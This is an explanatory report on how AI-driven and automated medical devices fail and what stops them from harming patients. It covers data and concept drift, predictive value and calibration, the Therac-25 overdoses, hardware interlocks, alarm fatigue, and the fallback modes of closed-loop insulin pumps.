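# Fail-safes and human oversight for AI-driven medical devices

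## How AI-driven medical devices go wrong, and what can step in

An AI-driven medical device is medical equipment or software whose output depends on a trained model or an automatic control algorithm. A trained model is a program that derives its rules from past examples, such as thousands of scans with known diagnoses. A control algorithm continuously adjusts a machine in response to a measurement. Fail-safes are features that limit harm when the device stops working as intended. Human oversight means that a person checks the output, watches the device work or takes over from it.

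How much protection a patient needs depends on what stands between the device and the patient's body. A sepsis alert is software that advises staff. It uses vital signs and laboratory results from the hospital's records to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and displays a warning. It gives no drug, so a wrong estimate does harm only through what the staff then do or fail to do. An automated insulin pump is equipment that acts on the patient. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm computes a dose and the pump delivers it, which engineers call closed-loop control. Other equipment depends on a network, such as a bedside monitor that sends its alarms to a nurses' station. The patient can be in danger even when the monitor works perfectly, because the alarm may never arrive.

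No sharp line separates AI devices that advise from those that act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, publishes an educational *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* that places "assistive" and "autonomous" AI on a spectrum. Its assistive examples include a wearable monitor that alerts the user when a vital sign leaves the normal range. Its autonomous example is software that picks out normal X-rays and writes the reports with no radiologist involved. That software has no physical contact with patients, but if no doctor looks at the image afterwards, there is as little to stop a missed tumour from harming the patient as there is with a wrong dose of insulin.

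### How many devices there are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the same total for the FDA's 4 September update, in which the latest decision is dated 29 June. The growth is recent, with 18 of the devices dating from 2016 and 335 from 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230, about three quarters, so the typical device helps to produce or interpret a medical image.

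The total comes from a list that the FDA says is not comprehensive. On the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency explains that it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. A self-dosing pump could easily be missing if its maker describes the algorithm in ordinary control-engineering language. The FDA also adds older devices after the fact, so counts from different months do not match.

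A device can also be on the list without anyone having shown that patients do better with it. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and the medical literature for every device on the list up to early December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. This kind of search misses trials that do not name the product, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

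Most of the testing that does happen uses stored data. In its 2025 *Request For Public Comment* on how makers and hospitals measure performance after deployment, the FDA acknowledged that retrospective tests and static benchmarks can set a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in the clinic change.

### Faults, drift and misalignment

A fault is a breakdown, such as a loose sensor, a dead battery or a server that stops responding. A programming error also counts as a fault, even though it was there from the start, because the program departs from its specification. Faults are often the easiest failures to detect automatically, since designers can anticipate and test for missing signals or physically impossible readings.

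*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how clinical models degrade, describes a "hard failure" in which a single bad input, such as an extreme laboratory value or an unreadable image, produces a confident but wrong prediction. The cause may be a broken instrument, but it may also be that the patient is unlike anyone in the training data, in which case no component has failed.

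Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data or clinical practice that can make a deployed model perform differently from how it was tested. Nothing breaks. The software is identical to the version that passed its tests, and the hospital around it has moved. Write $X$ for the inputs to a model (age, blood pressure, the pixels of a scan) and $Y$ for the outcome that it is meant to predict. Guan and colleagues then separate the possible changes by which probability moves:

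- In data drift the inputs change, so $P(X)$ is different, while the same input still implies the same outcome. Their example is a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. A perfect model would not suffer from this. Real models do, because they are accurate mainly in the regions where they had plenty of examples.
- In a change of prevalence, which statisticians call label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so $P(Y)$ is different, while sick patients look the way sick patients always did. An outbreak does this.
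- In concept drift the link itself changes, so $P(Y \mid X)$ is different and the same input should now get a different answer. New clinical guidelines that redefine who counts as having a disease are the standard case.

Ordinary events cause many of these failures. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new treatment protocols and a change of laboratory hardware among the events that can make a model's predictions fail. If a new analyser reads slightly higher than the old one, every model input that depends on it shifts.

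The terminology is unsettled. In its request, the FDA uses data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), from an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, distinguishes covariate, target and concept drift. Separating them is more useful because the repairs differ. If only prevalence has changed, rescaling the model's probabilities can be enough. After concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes in the old examples no longer holds, so someone has to collect new ones. Concept drift is also harder to detect because the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

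The speed of the change also matters. Guan and colleagues point out that an abrupt change causes a sharp drop in performance that looks like an anomaly, whereas a slow decline can go unnoticed unless someone measures performance continuously. The UK group says speed and severity should determine how a maker or regulator responds.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system was built or trained to pursue and what its users and patients need from it. Suppose a developer wants to predict which patients on a ward are deteriorating. The records don't label deterioration, so the developer trains the model on transfers to intensive care instead. In a hospital that is short of beds, the model learns partly who was sick and partly who got a bed. It will give low scores to the kinds of patients the hospital used to overlook, yet it may predict transfers well enough to pass every accuracy test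 against the records. More data of the same kind or better hardware would not help. Lunde's three devices matter most here, because a trial that follows patients may reveal that the developer chose the wrong label, which a test against that label cannot do.

After an accident, it can be very hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. In February 2026 Reuters reported on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and by late 2025 these described at least 10 injured people. The increase does not establish that the AI caused harm, because such reports may be incomplete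 and do not determine causes, and a raw count doesn't account for how many operations surgeons performed with the system. Integra LifeSciences, the present owner, says that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Even if the software did mislead a surgeon, the reports could not show whether a component failed, the patient's anatomy lay outside what the model had learned, or the algorithm worked as its designers intended but the design was wrong.

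Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a recall means that someone confirmed a problem. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, according to a research letter cited by Reuters. That is roughly twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. The performance of products recalled this early had little time to drift, so faults and limited testing before launch seem likelier explanations for these recalls.

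### What the accuracy figures mean

Developers usually describe a diagnostic model by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone. Both look backwards from a known diagnosis. A nurse facing an alert needs the opposite, the probability that this flagged patient is ill, and that is the positive predictive value (PPV):

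$$PPV = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

A model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are correct, depends partly on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, which varies from ward to ward. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It correctly flags 80 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 80 of its 170 alerts are right, a PPV of about 47%. If the same model, unchanged, is used on 1,000 patients of whom only 20 are ill, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and its PPV falls to about 14%.

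| Patients with the disease | Caught | Missed | False alarms | All alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in 1,000 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| 100 in 1,000 (10%) | 80 | 20 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| 20 in 1,000 (2%) | 16 | 4 | 98 | 114 | 14% |

When the disease becomes rarer, the total number of alerts falls from 170 to 114. A manager who tracked only that total might be pleased, but staff on the ward would find that six in seven alerts were false. When the disease becomes more common, each alert is more likely to be correct, and the model misses twice as many people. The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, although in practice they often change too, for instance when the new patients have milder disease that is harder to detect.

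Many models output a risk rather than a yes or no. For these, the relevant property is calibration, which is how closely predicted risk matches observed frequency. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a disease, about 20% of them will have it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that will underpredict sepsis risk because it was trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do.

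If only the prevalence has changed, the size of the error can be calculated. The overall odds of sepsis were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high, so every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A patient for whom the model predicts a 20% risk has predicted odds of 0.25. The true odds are 0.25 × 2.25, or about 0.56, which is a risk of 36%. If the prevalence had fallen to 2% instead, a 20% score would mean a true risk of about 4%.

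Because every patient's odds change by the same factor, their order stays the same, and tests of how well the model ranks patients will not detect the problem. But a doctor who treats everyone above a fixed risk will now treat too many or too few people.

### Warning, handing over, falling back and stopping

Once a person or a system detects a failure, a device can respond in only a few ways. It can warn and carry on, hand the decision to a person, switch to a fallback mode, or stop. A fallback mode is a simpler way of working without automatic control, as when a self-dosing insulin pump returns to a preset rate. A trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance, requires the device or a member of staff to respond.

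A device's safe state is the least harmful condition it can enter after a failure. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam, which does little more than delay the patient's treatment. A ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient, so its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working at a reduced but adequate level after a failure.

Advisory software can stop safely only if staff can see that it has stopped and go back to their own judgement. On a ward that has come to rely on a sepsis alert, staff take a screen with no alert to mean that the patient is well, but a crashed program produces the same blank screen. Networked equipment has a related problem, because a warning about a lost connection cannot travel over that connection and has to sound at the bedside.

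Handing over to a person works only if that person is in a position to take over, and the two common forms of oversight differ in this respect. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads a recommendation and decides whether to order the drug. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A pump that adjusts its dose every few minutes through the night has to work this way because its wearer is asleep. (The FDA's glossary instead uses "human in the loop" to mean people giving a model feedback so that it improves.) The X-ray software that writes its own reports may have neither form of oversight for an individual image.

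Regulators have begun to treat a device's autonomy as a question of risk. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI, meaning systems that compose text or images. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper grades a device by how much it does on its own and how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. It also treats a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone.

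Approval of each output is probably the stronger protection against a single obvious error, but it does little about drift. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a 20% score now corresponds to an actual risk of 36%, because the change shows up only across hundreds of patients with recorded outcomes. The device's self-tests will also miss it if they check only for broken parts. The trigger therefore has to come from someone who compares predictions with outcomes over months, and few hospitals are set up to do this. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical equipment, announced in December that the FDA had hired it to build a surveillance system from 12 months of hospital data. Its vice-president for devices, Scott Lucas, said that hospitals report having no consistent way of knowing whether their deployed AI tools are performing as intended.

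## Software errors and the safe state, 1985 to 2006

Programming errors were the pressing problem in medical software three decades before hospitals began to worry about drift. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died from the effects. Its control program, which one person had written over several years, contained no trained model. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

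### How the Therac-25 overdosed its patients

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumours it delivered an electron beam directly, and magnets swept the beam to spread the dose. For deeper tumours it fired an electron current about 100 times as strong at a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam and absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each mode. A third turntable position, with a mirror and a lamp, was used for aiming, and the beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The main danger was that the machine would fire the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron or aiming position.

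An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks to prevent this. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds, as a microwave oven won't run with its door open. The Therac-20's interlocks were mechanical parts and separate circuits that worked whatever the computer did. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors and estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

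Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986, and both followed the same sequence:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the prescription was for electrons, and went on to the bottom of the form.
2. The program read the entry, set the beam for X-rays and started adjusting a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator saw her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and was back at the bottom before the eight seconds had passed. The program looked for edits only at the start of the adjustment, so it missed the change.
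4. Another part of the program, which positioned the turntable, did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. No check compared the two settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors measuring the dose, and the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". This looked like an underdose to the operator, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck him again as he was getting up from the table.

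The Tyler operator had good reason to treat the message as routine. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and most stoppages had nothing to do with safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a pause, an operator could resume treatment with a single keystroke up to five times before the software required a full reset. In Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, an operator resumed treatment this way while the screen read "no dose", and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The Tyler operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

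The sixth overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeated a loop hundreds of times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" on one of those passes, while the turntable was in the aiming position. AECL fixed the error by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one.

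The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler error, which killed two people in Texas, but the machine's hardware prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the error was only a nuisance. It blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class began, and nobody knew why until a physicist there traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the form.

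AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault, but it blamed a small position switch, redesigned it and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

### Interlocks, watchdogs and single faults

The repairs that the FDA accepted in 1987 restored hardware safeguards. AECL added a circuit that measured each pulse of radiation and shut off the beam after a single high reading, whatever the software was doing. The old software had waited for three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. AECL also added a sensor that read the turntable's angle separately and an interlock that blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

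An interlock of this kind works only if it is independent, sharing no sensor, processor or code with the part it guards. Such independence is getting rarer. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016) note in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* that manufacturers now build many safety interlocks in software. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, adds that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

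A watchdog timer protects against a program that freezes. It is a separate counter that runs down continuously, and the main program has to reset it every fraction of a second. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and a circuit forces the device into its safe state. A watchdog would probably not have helped in Tyler or Yakima, where the program kept running but did the wrong thing.

Self-tests at start-up check for damage that occurred while the device was not in use. The program adds up the contents of its memory, compares the total with a stored value called a checksum, and then tests the sensors and alarm. Therac-25 users complained that their machine had no checksum on the data it loaded from tape. But a checksum only confirms that a copy is exact, so it does not detect errors in the original program.

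These measures serve a broader rule, single-fault safety, under which no single failure may injure the patient. Self-tests matter because an interlock that has failed unnoticed leaves the patient one fault away from harm. Leveson and Turner added that engineers should count all the software as one component. If a designer assumes that the program can fail in any way at all, something outside it has to prevent the injury. The same reasoning applies to a trained model, whose errors are even harder to list in advance.

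ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, ranks the available protections. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the first choice as a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as a single-use device that nobody can reuse. Protective measures such as interlocks and alarms come second. Warnings, instructions and training come last because they depend on someone remembering them. The older Therac-6 was safer by design because it produced only X-rays and had no second mode to confuse with them. After the second Tyler accident, AECL started with instructions, writing to hospitals to ask them to pull off the cursor key and tape over the switch. The FDA rejected the letter because it did not mention the defect or the danger.

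### When stopping is dangerous

The hardware added to the Therac-25 protects patients by shutting off the beam. Other devices need a different safe state, as a comparison of four devices shows.

| Device | If it stops | If it keeps running wrongly | Least harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy beam | Treatment is late | Severe burns in under a second | Cut the beam automatically |
| Opioid pump | Pain returns | Breathing can fail | Stop and sound an alarm |
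| Pump for a drug that sustains blood pressure | Pressure can collapse within minutes | Pressure can rise dangerously | Continue at the last confirmed rate and sound an alarm |
| Ventilator | Brain injury or death within minutes | Excess pressure can damage the lungs | Give preset breaths within a pressure limit and sound an alarm |

The same model of pump may hold either kind of drug, so its maker cannot choose one safe state for every use.

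What separates the rows is time. Let $t_{help}$ be how long it takes a person to notice a fault, reach the patient and restore the treatment by other means. Let $t_{stop}$ be the time from loss of the treatment to injury, and $t_{run}$ the time from the start of wrong delivery to injury. Two rules follow:

- If $t_{run} < t_{help}$, the device has to end the wrong delivery by itself, because nobody will arrive soon enough.
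- If $t_{stop} < t_{help}$, the device has to be fail-operational, because the patient cannot wait for someone to restore the treatment.

A radiotherapy beam meets only the first condition, so an automatic cut-off is enough. A ventilator can meet both. It needs a way to end a dangerous breath and also a second source of power and control to deliver the next one. The answer depends on the setting as well as the machine, since a nurse beside the bed with a hand-operated breathing bag makes $t_{help}$ very short and a sleeping relative at home does not. (Self-dosing insulin pumps, which came later, handle the problem with fallback modes.)

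During surgery, staff sometimes pause a ventilator to keep the patient's lungs still for an X-ray. Lee and colleagues recount cases in which nobody restarted it and the patient died. One remedy is to let the X-ray machine pause and restart the ventilator. Lee and colleagues think it safer for the ventilator to transmit its breathing cycle, so that the X-ray machine can take the picture in the short gap between breaths. The ventilator then never stops, so nobody has to remember to restart it. Under ISO 14971, this is a first-choice solution.

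Opioid pumps show a limit of all these protections. The pump caps the number of doses however often the patient presses the button, but the cap does not protect the patient if a nurse loads the wrong concentration, if whoever programs the pump overestimates what the patient can tolerate, or if a relative presses the button while the patient sleeps. The pump is working correctly in each case, so a self-test finds nothing. Detecting the overdose requires measuring the patient's breathing, which usually means connecting the pump to another device.

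### Alarms as a way of calling someone

A device can leave the response to a person if it can summon one and $t_{help}$ is short enough. In August 2003 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 60601-1-8, which set common urgency-based alarm priorities for medical electrical equipment. A second edition followed in 2006.

The manufacturer assigns each alarm a priority based on how severe the possible harm is and how quickly it would occur. The standard's rationale, reproduced in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, distinguishes three speeds. Harm is immediate if it is likely within seconds to several minutes, as when the heart stops. It is prompt if it takes at least several minutes, as with most abnormal heart rhythms, and delayed if it takes many minutes to hours, as when a pump giving routine fluids fails. In its 2020 amendment, IEC specified that staff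 should interrupt their work for a high-priority alarm, rearrange it for a medium-priority one, and consider a low-priority one when planning what to do next. The rationale also states that some hazards develop too fast for any alarm, and that equipment with such hazards should protect the patient automatically.

Makers are supposed to give each alarm the lowest priority that the risk allows, because alarms compete for attention. When emergencies are rare, even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms, just as most sepsis alerts are wrong on a ward with little sepsis. Suppose a monitor tests a patient once a minute, never misses an emergency and is right 99% of the time when there is no emergency. In a day with one emergency, it will make 1,440 tests and sound about 14 false alarms and one real one. Actual loads are far heavier. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*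 cites a 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital in which one intensive care unit averaged 771 alerts per bed per day, or about one every two minutes.

How many of these alarms are false depends on how "false" is defined. In a study by Lawless, which the same paper describes, staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded every alarm for seven days. Of 2,176 alarms, 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and about 5% led to a change in treatment. Inokuchi and colleagues found 6.4% of 11,591 alarms clinically significant, which is close to Lawless's 5%. Yet a later summary of their work gives the false-alarm rate as 93.6%, because it counts every insignificant alarm as false. Counted that way, Lawless's false-alarm rate would rise from 68% to more than 94%. Published false-alarm rates, which run as high as 99.5%, are therefore hard to compare.

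To settle this, the 2020 amendment uses the test of whether experts would agree that an alarm needed action within the time its priority implies. A correct alarm can fail this test, and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief dip in blood oxygen. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, reports that less than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable.

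Outside intensive care, many alarms concern the monitor rather than the patient. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* analysed 6,571 stored alarms and found that 71.5% were about the equipment's technical status. Detached electrodes and oxygen probes made up 44% of the total.

Staff who hear alarms like these all day stop responding to them, as the Therac-25's operators did. The amendment calls this alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made safer alarm systems a national goal for 2014, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*.

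A common technique is to delay the sound until the condition has lasted several seconds. The average low-oxygen alarm in the gynaecological unit lasted only 27 seconds, so a short delay could silence many that resolve by themselves. The delay also holds back alarms for real emergencies, which matters little for prompt harm but a good deal for immediate harm.

Training is another approach. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports 200 hours of observation in intensive care, divided between the periods before and after workshops for nurses. False alarms fell from 79.5% of 694 alarms to 48.9% of 522, or from about 552 to 255. But true alarms rose from about 141 to 262, which better training does not obviously explain. Sicker patients in the second period might explain the rise, and if so, they also account for part of the fall in the proportion of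 false alarms.

A falling alarm count can also mean that staff have made the alarms useless. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, from the same rationale, warns that many operators respond to nuisance alarms by switching the system off or setting a limit so extreme that the alarm will never sound. A study that counts only alarms would record this as an improvement, so studies also need to count missed emergencies.

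## Automatic therapy and its fallback modes, 2007 to 2026

An alarm protects a patient only if someone answers it in time, whereas closed-loop equipment treats the patient without calling anyone. Its algorithm compares the latest sensor reading with a target, often every few minutes, and adjusts the actuator that delivers the therapy, usually a pump or a gas valve. The person in charge is on the loop, meaning they supervise the device without approving each adjustment, and may be asleep, so most of the protection has to be in the design.

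The IEC published a standard for equipment that adjusts therapy automatically, IEC 60601-1-10, in 2007 and amended it in 2020. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) builds on that standard and covers insulin pumps, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and pumps for blood-pressure drugs. Makers don't have to follow the guidance, but it describes what the agency hopes to find in an application.

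### The rules around the loop

Take a pump that gives a drug to keep up the blood pressure of a patient in intensive care. If its maker followed the FDA's recommendations, its safety features would work roughly like this:

1. Before automatic control starts, the pump needs its entrance criteria, meaning the information about the patient and the equipment that the algorithm depends on. Here they might include the patient's weight, the drug's concentration and a steady pressure signal.
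2. During automatic control, fixed limits hold the output within a safe range whatever the algorithm computes. They can cap the rate, how fast the rate changes and the total dose over time.
3. Checks on the sensor look for missing, noisy or implausible readings and for a slow loss of calibration. A pressure that drops to zero in a fraction of a second probably means that a line has come loose.
4. If a check fails, the pump enters its fallback mode. In the FDA's example, a pump whose sensor has disconnected carries on at a predetermined rate and notifies the user.
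5. As automatic control ends, the pump gives the user its exit criteria. The phrase sounds like a list of conditions for stopping, but the FDA defines it as the information that the user receives at that moment.

The cap on the total has to count any drug the patient has received but not yet responded to. Insulin delivered under the skin, for example, takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so an algorithm that ignored the delay would find glucose still high five minutes later and dose again. After an hour of this, all the doses would take effect together.

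Handing control to a person needs care because they may not have been following events. The FDA recommends that the device show why it changed mode, which mode it is in, how much drug it gave automatically, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. The fallback mode should not hinder the user. The manufacturer should also allow for users' reaction time and verify that they can do what the fallback mode requires. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave by hand, since otherwise its running total will be wrong.

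Automatic control can also hide the illness it is compensating for. If the patient starts to bleed slowly, the pump raises the dose, the blood pressure stays on target and the low-pressure alarm stays silent. Staff may not discover the bleeding until the pump has reached its maximum rate and the pressure falls. The FDA therefore wants devices to display how much therapy they are giving and to warn the user when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected. It also recommends logging every mode change and intervention, which would help investigators work out what kind of failure had occurred.

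The guidance offers much less on trained models. The FDA states that it makes no specific recommendations about machine learning and invites makers to discuss their plans with it. It asks them to describe the model, how they trained it and how closely the patients in the training data resemble those the device will treat. But the guidance sets no standard for how well a learned controller should work for a patient unlike those in its training data.

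### From withholding insulin to dosing it

Automated insulin pumps apply these rules in people's homes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to a seizure or loss of consciousness. Too little lets glucose climb over several hours and can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A pump gives a small background dose all day, and the wearer adds a larger dose at each meal.

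Early automation could only withhold insulin. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* describes how Medtronic's 530G and 630G pumps stopped delivery once glucose fell below a threshold, while its 640G stopped when it predicted low glucose. *Current Diabetes Technology* explains that the predictive version can stop insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reaches the preset level, and restarts it once glucose has recovered. This was a cautious way to begin, because an algorithm that can only stop a pump can't cause an overdose.

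Meanwhile, researchers were testing algorithms that could also raise the dose. According to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, a European project began work on one in 2000, and a 2008 trial by Weinzimer and colleagues was the first to show a significant improvement in overnight glucose. In September 2016 the FDA approved the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. It is called a hybrid closed loop because the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

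The 670G adjusts the background dose every five minutes with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard method in engineering. If $e$ is the gap between the glucose reading and the target, the dose rate $u$ is

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second to how long it has been high, and the third to how fast it is changing. The $K$s are fixed weights. Medtronic adds a correction that lowers the dose when earlier insulin is still active.

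Its successor, the 780G, also gives automatic correction doses and lets the wearer choose a lower target. Two competitors, Tandem's Control-IQ and CamDiab's CamAPS FX, use model predictive control, which simulates glucose over the next few hours under different doses and picks the best dose. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* lists these systems alongside Diabeloop's DBLG1, which combines machine learning with a model of the body and a set of expert rules. Most of these algorithms therefore have a structure that an engineer can write down and analyse, although several adapt to the wearer over time.

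### When readings stop or the pump reaches its limit

The 780G has a two-stage fallback. When the pump no longer has usable readings, it switches to "Safe Basal", a cautious background dose that doesn't depend on current glucose. Automatic control resumes if the wearer calibrates or replaces the sensor in time; otherwise, Safe Basal times out and the pump leaves automatic mode. This fallback appears in the exit records of the pump's main trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, in which Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) followed 157 adolescents and adults for about 90 days.

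An earlier version of the Cambridge algorithm behind CamAPS FX had a simpler rule. Under the trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump returned to its preprogrammed dose within 30 minutes of losing the sensor, without any action by the wearer. The time limit matters because the last command before the signal disappeared might have been extreme. Suppose the normal dose is 1 unit an hour and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the last command was to stop, the wearer misses half a unit in half an hour, which leaves glucose about 25 mg/dL higher than the normal dose would. If it was to deliver 4 units an hour, the wearer gets 1.5 extra units, which leaves glucose about 75 mg/dL lower, the dangerous direction. Most people could survive either error, but not four hours at 4 units an hour.

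As another fallback, the pump in the Cambridge system could use its own low-glucose feature to suspend insulin delivery if the algorithm failed while the sensor still worked. If the sensor failed too, only the preprogrammed dose remained.

The same protocol capped the maximum infusion. A cap limits the harm from a falsely high reading, but glucose can stay high while the pump is already delivering the maximum. Blocked tubing gives the algorithm much the same data, with the pump set to maximum delivery and glucose still rising because no insulin is getting through. Raising the cap would be useless in that case and dangerous once the tubing cleared. A warning about prolonged maximum delivery is useful because someone has to check the pump. On the 780G, delivery limits were not among the three most common reasons for leaving automatic mode.

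Carlson and colleagues counted 1.2 exits from automatic mode per person per week. Wearers switched the mode off themselves 0.3 times a week, and Safe Basal timed out 0.5 times a week because of a missed calibration or an expired sensor. About a quarter of exits, or roughly one per person every three weeks, came between midnight and 6 a.m., so exits were about as frequent at night as at other times. Exits were uncommon, but people did not reverse them quickly. Participants spent 94.9% of their time in closed loop, which leaves 8.6 hours a week outside it, or about seven hours for each exit.

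A preprogrammed dose is a reasonable safe state for a few hours on an ordinary day, because harm from a slightly wrong insulin dose builds up slowly, whereas stopping insulin altogether would in time be dangerous. It works less well when the wearer is ill and needs far more insulin than usual, and automatic control may struggle then as well. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, recommends switching closed-loop systems to manual mode when an inpatient is unwell, because insulin needs can change sharply from one day to the next. This switch depends on a clinician's judgement about the patient, not on a fault in the pump. A person who is well and in hospital for a short procedure may be able to leave the system running.

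### Why users left automatic mode

The 670G's forced exits and calibration demands were safety features working as designed, but together they led many people to stop using automatic mode. In the trials that supported the system's approval, children, adolescents and adults spent a median of 80.6%, 75.8% and 88.0% of their time in automatic mode, respectively. Keeping people in automatic mode was harder in ordinary clinics. Lal, Basina and colleagues followed 79 users aged 9 to 61 in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019). At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months and 33% by twelve. Of the 26 who had stopped at a year, 16 blamed the sensor and only 3 mentioned fear of hypoglycaemia.

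The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that 16 of 83 young patients at a Boston clinic also stopped using the 670G within months, mainly because it needed too many calibrations or kept forcing them out of automatic mode. The pump required a finger-prick blood test every 12 hours, plus an extra one whenever it prompted for it.

Young people did worst. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports a study by Berget and colleagues in which 30% of children and young adults had stopped using the 670G by six months and only about half were still using automatic mode. In a conference abstract with a year of follow-up, Berget reported that 49% had stopped using automatic mode. Over that year, sensor use fell from 78% to 55%, and time with glucose in the target range fell from 61%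 to 54%.

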